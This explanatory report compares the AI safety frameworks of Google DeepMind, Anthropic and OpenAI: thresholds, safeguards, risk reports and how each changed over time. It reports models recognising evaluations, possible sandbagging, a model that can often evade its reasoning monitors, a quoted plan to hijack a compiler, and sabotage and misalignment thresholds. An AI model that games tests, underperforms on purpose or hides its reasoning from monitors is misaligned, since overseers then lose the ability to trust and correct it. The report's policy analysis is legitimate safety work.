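| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | Below the critical level | No tracked or critical level reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Possibly approaching the critical level | Possibly approaching the CBRN critical level (for biology) and the tracked stealth level |

The alert for cyber attacks has gone off for four models in a row, so the company no longer learns anything new from it. Its decision now depends on the closer assessment, which relies on tests such as the 13 simulated attacks and on how experts interpret the results.

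### Who may use a model that has reached a level

Once a model reaches a level, staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. They consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely the company plans to release the model, how often people have attempted the relevant kind of misuse, and how much the model might improve after the assessment. For a critical level, they add a safety case. The company's governance reviewers must accept the remaining risk before an external release, and they review the safety case again if an incident or other new evidence materially changes it.

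The conditions differ between the misuse levels and the critical levels for ML R&D:

| Use of the model | Misuse levels | ML R&D critical levels |
|---|---|---|
| External release | Deployment safeguards and security | Deployment safeguards and security |
| High-risk internal use | Security only | Deployment safeguards and security |
| Other internal use | Security only | Security only |
| Further development | Security only | Security only |

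High-risk internal use means work by Google employees, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems, that could enable a severe threat. The rules differ because a misaligned model, or one that speeds up research faster than anyone can oversee it, could do harm without any outside user. A terrorist can't use a model available only to Google employees, and the company believes that background checks and access limits deal well enough with the risk from employees.

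Neither set of rules requires deployment safeguards for further development. Google DeepMind could keep training a model that had reached automation level 1, its highest ML R&D level, with no working safeguard against misalignment. Further development does require security, but the company can meet that requirement by judging its existing protection adequate.

One defence of this rule is that developers need a model to test safeguards on, and training does not give the public access to it. The rule is harder to defend for misalignment, because a model in training may already be running code and using tools. Google DeepMind appears to recognise this danger. It hardened and scanned the training environments for Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi's review of the model's safety report. But the framework does not require such measures before training continues.

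### Gemini 4 Argon

Argon was harder to handle under these rules than earlier Gemini models. Besides the critical levels for CBRN and cyber attacks, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model was "approaching" the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, according to the summary that thezvi quotes. The term fits the framework awkwardly, because the company must make a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level, and its Gemini 3 Pro report used a separate label for a model that might already be *at* one. It is therefore unclear whether Argon required a safety case.

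The company added safeguards and at first restricted access. Automated classifiers screen use of the model, staff can act against accounts, and a dedicated team responds when monitors flag the model's actions or written reasoning. Google first offered the model to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Trusted defenders and Google's internal teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*). Before general release, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), its monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which the model runs. The company also took part in the US government's voluntary process for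 access before release (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon*).

For these first users, vetting replaced the refusals and filters that a public release would need. This is reasonable in cyber security because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, but it makes safety depend on choosing the right people and on nobody stealing their access.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It also reports that some components of the work were becoming automated, though humans remained involved. Both findings come from a broad assessment of the company's own research, which is the kind of evidence that version 3.1 allows. They are more relevant to the acceleration level than a benchmark score, but outsiders cannot independently check them.

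Argon's test results are also harder to trust because, according to thezvi, it shows much more awareness of evaluations than earlier models, though he finds mixed evidence on how much this matters. He quotes reasoning in which the model rejects a plan to hijack a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behavior is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a possibility that Google DeepMind examined in its CBRN assessment.

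One response is to read the model's reasoning, which Google DeepMind calls one of its most effective monitoring techniques. It avoids training Argon against these monitors, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Argon can still often defeat the monitoring when it has an incentive to, but it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection, because a harmful plan that is hard to carry out will usually need a lot of reasoning.

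### Late and thin reporting

Google has not always published these assessments when it releases a model. According to thezvi, it provided a model card and safety results at the public release of Gemini 3, but not at that of Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, says that the company planned one detailed technical report for each model family and would publish the report on the 2.5 series once the series was generally available.

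This defence would be stronger if few people could use a preview. The risk depends on who has access to a model, whatever the company calls the release. Version 3.1 rightly requires the full assessment before the first external release, except for low-risk releases, but it sets no deadline for publishing the results.

The amount of detail has varied as well. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute rated the reporting of biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and highly detailed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The separate report on Gemini 3 Pro was a clear improvement, but the company did not keep it up for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes that model's card as thin, with only a quick summary of the framework tests. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only one full safety report, the one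 on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the same series, which may explain the short treatment, but readers had good reason to want its scores because it was more capable at cyber tasks and had set off the cyber alert.

The Argon report is 217 pages long, and a separate model card is 14. Google DeepMind says it expanded its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks requires more transparency and public accountability. Thezvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating, because he could not tell what some of the scores meant and the company described its safeguards vaguely to protect trade secrets. He also objected that the company compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on which made Argon look better.

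Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and began giving it to the vetted defenders. Its public post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. The two-week gap matters less for a small group of vetted users than it would for a public release, but these users were getting the model without its cyber guardrails.

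## What were Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and what has replaced them?

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) began as a single scale for both how dangerous a model was and what safeguards it needed. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the protections on its current models, but since February 2026 it has not used them to specify what future models will require. Its policy now has four thresholds instead. For each, the company states what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

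### One number for a model and its safeguards

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), set out in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), on laboratory biosafety levels. A lab's biosafety level sets its precautions according to the pathogens it handles, and a lab that takes on a more dangerous pathogen may have to adopt every precaution required at a higher level. Anthropic used the same number for a model's dangerous abilities and for the protections it needed, so an "ASL-3 model" was one with certain dangerous abilities that required "ASL-3 safeguards".

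Language models were essentially chat interfaces at the time, according to Anthropic's post announcing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what safeguards would suit models several generations away. It promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below.

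Anthropic hoped that its staff would build safeguards faster if it could not launch a model without them. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act. It expected to need governments' help at the highest safety levels, since one company probably could not stop a determined state from misusing its models.

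The first version also required specified tests every three months, 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's best performance, and a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and the threshold. After a year, Anthropic reported several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer, because it had no technique that could predict one with confidence. The missing buffer matters much more than the three-day delay, because Anthropic had promised a safety margin that it could not measure.

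### ASLs become safeguards only

In version 2.0 (15 October 2024), Anthropic separated the two meanings. "ASL" now referred only to a group of safeguards, and capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. A single dangerous ability could require ASL-3 safeguards without Anthropic having to classify the whole model as ASL-3.

The policy's treatment of autonomous replication shows why this helped. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation, but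 not an automatic upgrade. The old tier had combined two dangers that call for different protections. Filters that block questions about pathogens, for example, would do little to stop a model from copying itself.

Version 2.0 also relaxed the rules on testing. Staff no longer had to run tests specified in advance, but they did have to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and replaced its detailed lists of safeguards with standards that the safeguards had to meet.

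The company still described what it was building for ASL-3, though it called the description non-binding. The deployment safeguards had four layers:

- access controls, which could vary with the user and the purpose;
- classifiers that screened requests and answers in real time;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might flag suspicious material for a stronger one;
- a rapid response to "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

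The security plans included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

### The promise to define the next level

In version 2.1 (31 March 2025), Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons, and split its AI research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Models could gain these abilities in any order, so grouping them into a single "next level" would have been arbitrary.

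This is a good reason to stop defining levels, but a weaker reason to give up the deadline. Under the old promise, Anthropic had to write its rules before it had a particular model to sell. It could have preserved this by promising to define the next threshold in each domain. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which is a looser commitment and may happen later.

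Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic activated it. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological threat involved many users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. But Anthropic overlooked that a thief could publish the weights, as Google DeepMind did in its reasoning about CBRN security. Google DeepMind has since introduced Security Level 2+, which does cover insiders.

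### Why Anthropic stopped defining future levels

Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic gave three reasons for it. The thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

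The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now put competitiveness and economic growth first. The third was that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

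Anthropic instead separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It also committed to two new kinds of document: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models every three to six months.

In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic explains that a specific list of controls for future abilities proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to say what a developer must argue about the risk from its models, and which attackers the argument must cover. This resembles Google DeepMind's use of safety cases. Anthropic's approach lets a company adopt better protections as they appear, but it makes a failure harder to prove, since outsiders can check a list of controls more easily than they can judge whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ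 greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

### The four thresholds of version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It still appeared to be current on 12 November, when the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The table paraphrases the thresholds in version 3.4.

| Threshold | When it applies | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
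|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. |
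| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon. | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Identify the worst paths to harm and advise policymakers on detection and response. | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4. |
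| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | A model has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports. | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage. |
| Automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs, assess alignment systematically, strengthen internal red teaming, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports. | Make strong arguments that neither outside users, including those backed by leading states, nor insiders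 nor the models themselves will cause catastrophe. Security would probably be near SL4. |

Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation for the first and third thresholds, but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't say whether it expects to do so for novel weapons, and for automated R&D it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. The likely attackers are strongest at these last two thresholds. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need SL4 security, but in its own plan it promises only protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3.

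Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusually precise. Its footnotes define a well-resourced team as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes, and scarce experts as perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. The baseline is the best AI of 2023, and the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Google DeepMind's CBRN level has no such figures. But Anthropic's threshold requires that a team with the model be able to complete every step from design to dissemination. As in Google DeepMind's simulated cyber attacks, a model that left one hard step unsolved might not count, however much it helped with the rest.

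The misalignment threshold depends on both what a model can do and how a company uses it. The same model might reach the threshold at a company that uses it to help train its successor, but not at one that offers it only as a chatbot. The industry argument can at first rely on the limits of a model's abilities. As those limits become harder to demonstrate, developers would also need code review, internal monitoring and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive its users.

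Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment risk on eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Such a review may find mistakes, but Claude's approval is poor evidence that Claude is safe.

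In the policy, Anthropic calls for more caution on this point once research is automated. AI systems might then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. It also recommends controls on human insiders that would apply even to a company's chief executive.

### No threshold for cyber attacks

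None of the four thresholds covers cyber attacks, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have thresholds for them. Version 3.4 gives no specific reason for the omission. Its introduction says only that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Anthropic defines these generally as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other risks to its usage policy and other work.

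Anthropic may have judged that even a very damaging cyber attack falls short of that standard. That judgment would be debatable, because a long failure of power grids or payment systems across several countries could meet the standard. A model skilled at hacking could also help someone steal the weights of other models, whose protection the policy treats as essential.

In practice, Anthropic restricts help with cyber attacks. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has classifiers that block high-risk requests about cyber security and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model without some of these blocks. However, Anthropic's policy sets no level of cyber ability at which the company must strengthen its cyber safeguards.

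### From thresholds to system cards

In its system cards, which describe each model's tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic calls the non-novel weapons threshold CB-1 and the novel weapons threshold CB-2. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached.

"Treats as reached" is a weaker claim than "has reached". The first wording matches the precautionary approach Anthropic described in February, in which doubt about the model leads to more protection, reversing the usual burden of proof.

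Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, which calls for protections at least equal to ASL-3. If it had also treated CB-2 as reached, its own plan would have extended these protections to more kinds of use and added work with policymakers. Only its recommendation for the industry includes the much larger step to security near SL4. Wrongly deciding that the model had not reached CB-2 would therefore have a modest effect on what Anthropic has promised to do, but a large effect on what it thinks safety requires.

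System cards come out with new models, while Risk Reports follow their own schedule and cover all public models together, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than earlier ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If an internal model significantly raises the risks from misalignment or automated R&D, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. Google DeepMind's framework has no comparable deadline for internal use.

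Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about development and deployment in light of it. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

### The threshold for AI research

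Before version 3.0, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level work. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently, as it had noted for Opus 4.5, and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it now published one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because staff did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without first having to decide whether the model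 had crossed it.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. It moved the misalignment risks to their own threshold, and its threshold for automated research no longer covered a model that could do only entry-level work. Like Google DeepMind when it revised its CBRN level, Anthropic had raised a threshold just as its models came close to it. But Anthropic continued the safety analysis attached to the old threshold, which makes the change easier to defend.

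Anthropic soon had to amend the new threshold. In April, it clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of progress in AI abilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not show that. But the threshold now depends partly on factors other than a model's abilities, such as how quickly other sources of progress decline. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

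By late 2026 the estimates were close to the line:

| Date | Assessment of Anthropic's progress |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. |
| September | The Opus 5.5 system card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5. |
| 5 November | METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. |
| 9 November | The Mythos 5.2 system card says that model has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain. |
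| 10 November | Anthropic says in a stock-market filing that it has met the threshold. |

Zinner reports that METR had access to a private version of the August report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

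METR's estimate that progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data alone therefore cannot show whether the pace has doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

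In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since the company may "observe or expect" a doubling. The decision can also be consistent with the Mythos card, because the card concerns a single model and the decision concerns the direction of the company's research.

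Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. A company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards too late. However, outsiders cannot check the forecasts. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

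Meeting the threshold means that the company plan in the table applies. Anthropic had already finished one part of the plan, its red-teaming goal, on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to have an internal method that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Any future Risk Report that covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions must also go to an external reviewer.

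The plan includes no delay, and Anthropic's only commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do. On 30 November, however, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes "to formalize over time". For now, Anthropic could shorten or drop them without breaking its policy.

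### Did version 3 weaken the policy?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 has no such unconditional promise. In a list of criticisms quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk.

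Amodei answered the list at length, partly with examples of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. They are evidence of how Anthropic's current leaders behave, but past good conduct cannot fully replace a binding policy, which is most useful when leaders change or come under greater pressure.

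Anthropic's argument about rigidity addresses only part of this criticism. It explains why the company no longer lists the controls that future models will need, but version 2.0 had already replaced such lists with broader standards while keeping the promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. A company can therefore promise to wait until a model is safe without specifying in advance how it will make it safe.

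Anthropic has a separate argument for giving up the promise itself. It says that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic was open about the change. But by its own account, the situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before keeping it had caused that harm. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

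Anthropic credits the old requirement with pushing it to develop the classifiers it needed for ASL-3. The Roadmap is supposed to provide similar pressure. Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals early, but it set those goals itself and chose ones it thought achievable. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Under the old policy, missing safeguards were supposed to hold up a model, whereas Anthropic only has to report a missed Roadmap goal in its next Risk Report.

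## How do OpenAI's risk levels work, and what happened when a model reached Critical?

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave each model a *risk score* of Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scores with two *capability thresholds*, High and Critical, in three categories. The two versions are easy to confuse because both use the words "High" and "Critical".

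On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at its top risk level. It released the model two days later. Its framework at the time called for halting development at that level until OpenAI had specified strong enough safeguards.

### The 2023 scorecard

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. It defined each grade separately for each category. For CBRN, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and a Medium model helped existing experts create a known threat. A High model gave that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new threat. A Critical model could help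 anyone create a known threat, enable the development of a highly dangerous new agent, or complete the whole process through connected equipment.

At the lowest persuasion grade, a model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. The next grades compared it with a typical newspaper opinion piece and then with someone who can change the views of a whole country. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

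Staff were to grade each category twice, before and after safeguards. For the first grade, they tested the most dangerous version of the model they could make, including versions trained further for the misuse in question. For the second, they ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards. The highest grade in any category set the overall grade, because OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

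Take an invented model with these scores:

| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Medium |
| CBRN | High | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **High** | **Medium** |

Before safeguards, this model could make skilled attackers about twice as productive at key tasks and help a person with basic training create a CBRN threat. It is as persuasive as an ordinary opinion piece, and it acts only on explicit instructions, one step at a time. Because its overall score is High, OpenAI must strengthen security so that nobody can steal the model and strip out its safeguards. Staff then train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters. When testers attack the protected version, they get only help that existing experts could use. This lowers the CBRN score to Medium, which makes the overall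 score after safeguards Medium too, so OpenAI may release the model.

If the filters had failed and the CBRN score had stayed at High, OpenAI could not have released the model but could have kept training it. If more training had then enabled the model to survive and replicate on the internet with minimal instruction, its autonomy score would have been Critical. OpenAI would have had to bring that score down to High before making the model more capable, and to Medium before releasing it. It would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start such tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI could have kept working on making the model safer throughout.

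Some safeguards were hard to score under this system. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties might lower its score to Medium. But restricting access does not change how a model performs on a test, so someone would have had to judge how much the restriction reduced the danger. OpenAI also called its definitions of the grades from Medium to Critical "speculative".

A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. The Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, reviewed the team's cases and recommended action. The company's leaders made the final decision and could act without the group, though the board could reverse their decisions.

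### From risk scores to capability thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI said they had played no operational part in its work, which is only partly convincing. A Medium score before safeguards had triggered nothing, but OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards.

Under version 2, a model that crosses the High threshold stays High regardless of its safeguards, but OpenAI may release it once those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old rules already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored High before safeguards, provided that it scored Medium afterwards. Version 2 distinguishes more clearly between what a model can do and how much risk remains, but it no longer has a scale for the remaining risk, and "sufficiently" leaves more to the judgement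 of the people deciding.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind also uses the word "severe" in its critical capability levels, but gives no such figures. OpenAI's figures are rough, but outsiders can use them to argue about whether a given danger belongs in the framework.

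### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

To become a *tracked category*, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: at least one plausible scenario ends in severe harm.
- *Net new*: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors by using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
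- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

The three categories that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five more capabilities into *research categories*, which have no High or Critical thresholds of their own. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

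OpenAI's system relies on test results, so it makes sense to require that a risk be measurable. But this requirement can keep a very severe danger off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI points to physical barriers to building them, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, but also says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

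Some research categories affect decisions. If a model has crossed a threshold in a tracked category and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its protections would still hold. If a model might be sandbagging, staff must find a way to overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on its abilities. For autonomous replication, however, the only response listed is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI had included replication in its Critical grade for autonomy in 2023. It demoted replication to a research category six months after Anthropic had reduced the same ability to a checkpoint, because OpenAI said its account of the threat was not yet mature.

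### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because, it said, the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and many needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its rules on political campaigning and lobbying, the published guidelines for its models' behaviour, and investigations of misuse. It also supports state legislation on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

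These measures do not replace a threshold. A rule against political campaigning restricts what customers may do, but it does not require OpenAI to withhold a model for being too persuasive, and it does not restrain anyone who has stolen the weights.

OpenAI also did not address its own earlier reasoning. In 2023 it wrote that a High model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and that a Critical one would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. If that was right, the harm could well be severe, and it could also be irremediable, since a country can't easily undo the effects of a manipulated election. The fifth criterion excludes most slow, cumulative harm, but OpenAI chose that criterion.

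Google DeepMind also expected manipulation to cause harm slowly and society to have some defences. It therefore recommended moderate security, but still set a critical capability level for manipulation.

Persuasion is hard to test, as the limits of Google DeepMind's chatbot experiment showed. That is the best argument for OpenAI's choice, but it doesn't justify removing persuasion entirely. OpenAI created research categories partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously, and persuasion would have fitted there.

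### What High and Critical mean in each category

The table shortens OpenAI's definitions. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Category | High | Safeguards required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables people with basic relevant training to create known threats | High-standard security; High-standard protection against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
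| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The same, plus protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Without human intervention, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
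| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | High-standard security | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not specify any.

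The High threshold for self-improvement does not require deployment safeguards. OpenAI treats it mainly as the point by which its preparations for Critical should be well advanced. One of the two tests for Critical in this category could come too late, because a model meets it only after research has run five times as fast for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, but does not say how to recognise such a system.

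OpenAI also changed some of its thresholds in 2025. A cyber model previously had to find exploits "across all software projects" to reach Critical, which nobody could test. The new standard, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to reach and check. In biology, OpenAI made the High threshold harder to reach. In 2023, a model scored High if it enabled an expert to develop a weak new threat, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic new threats. In version 2, that ability alone reaches neither High nor Critical, so OpenAI has lost a useful warning.

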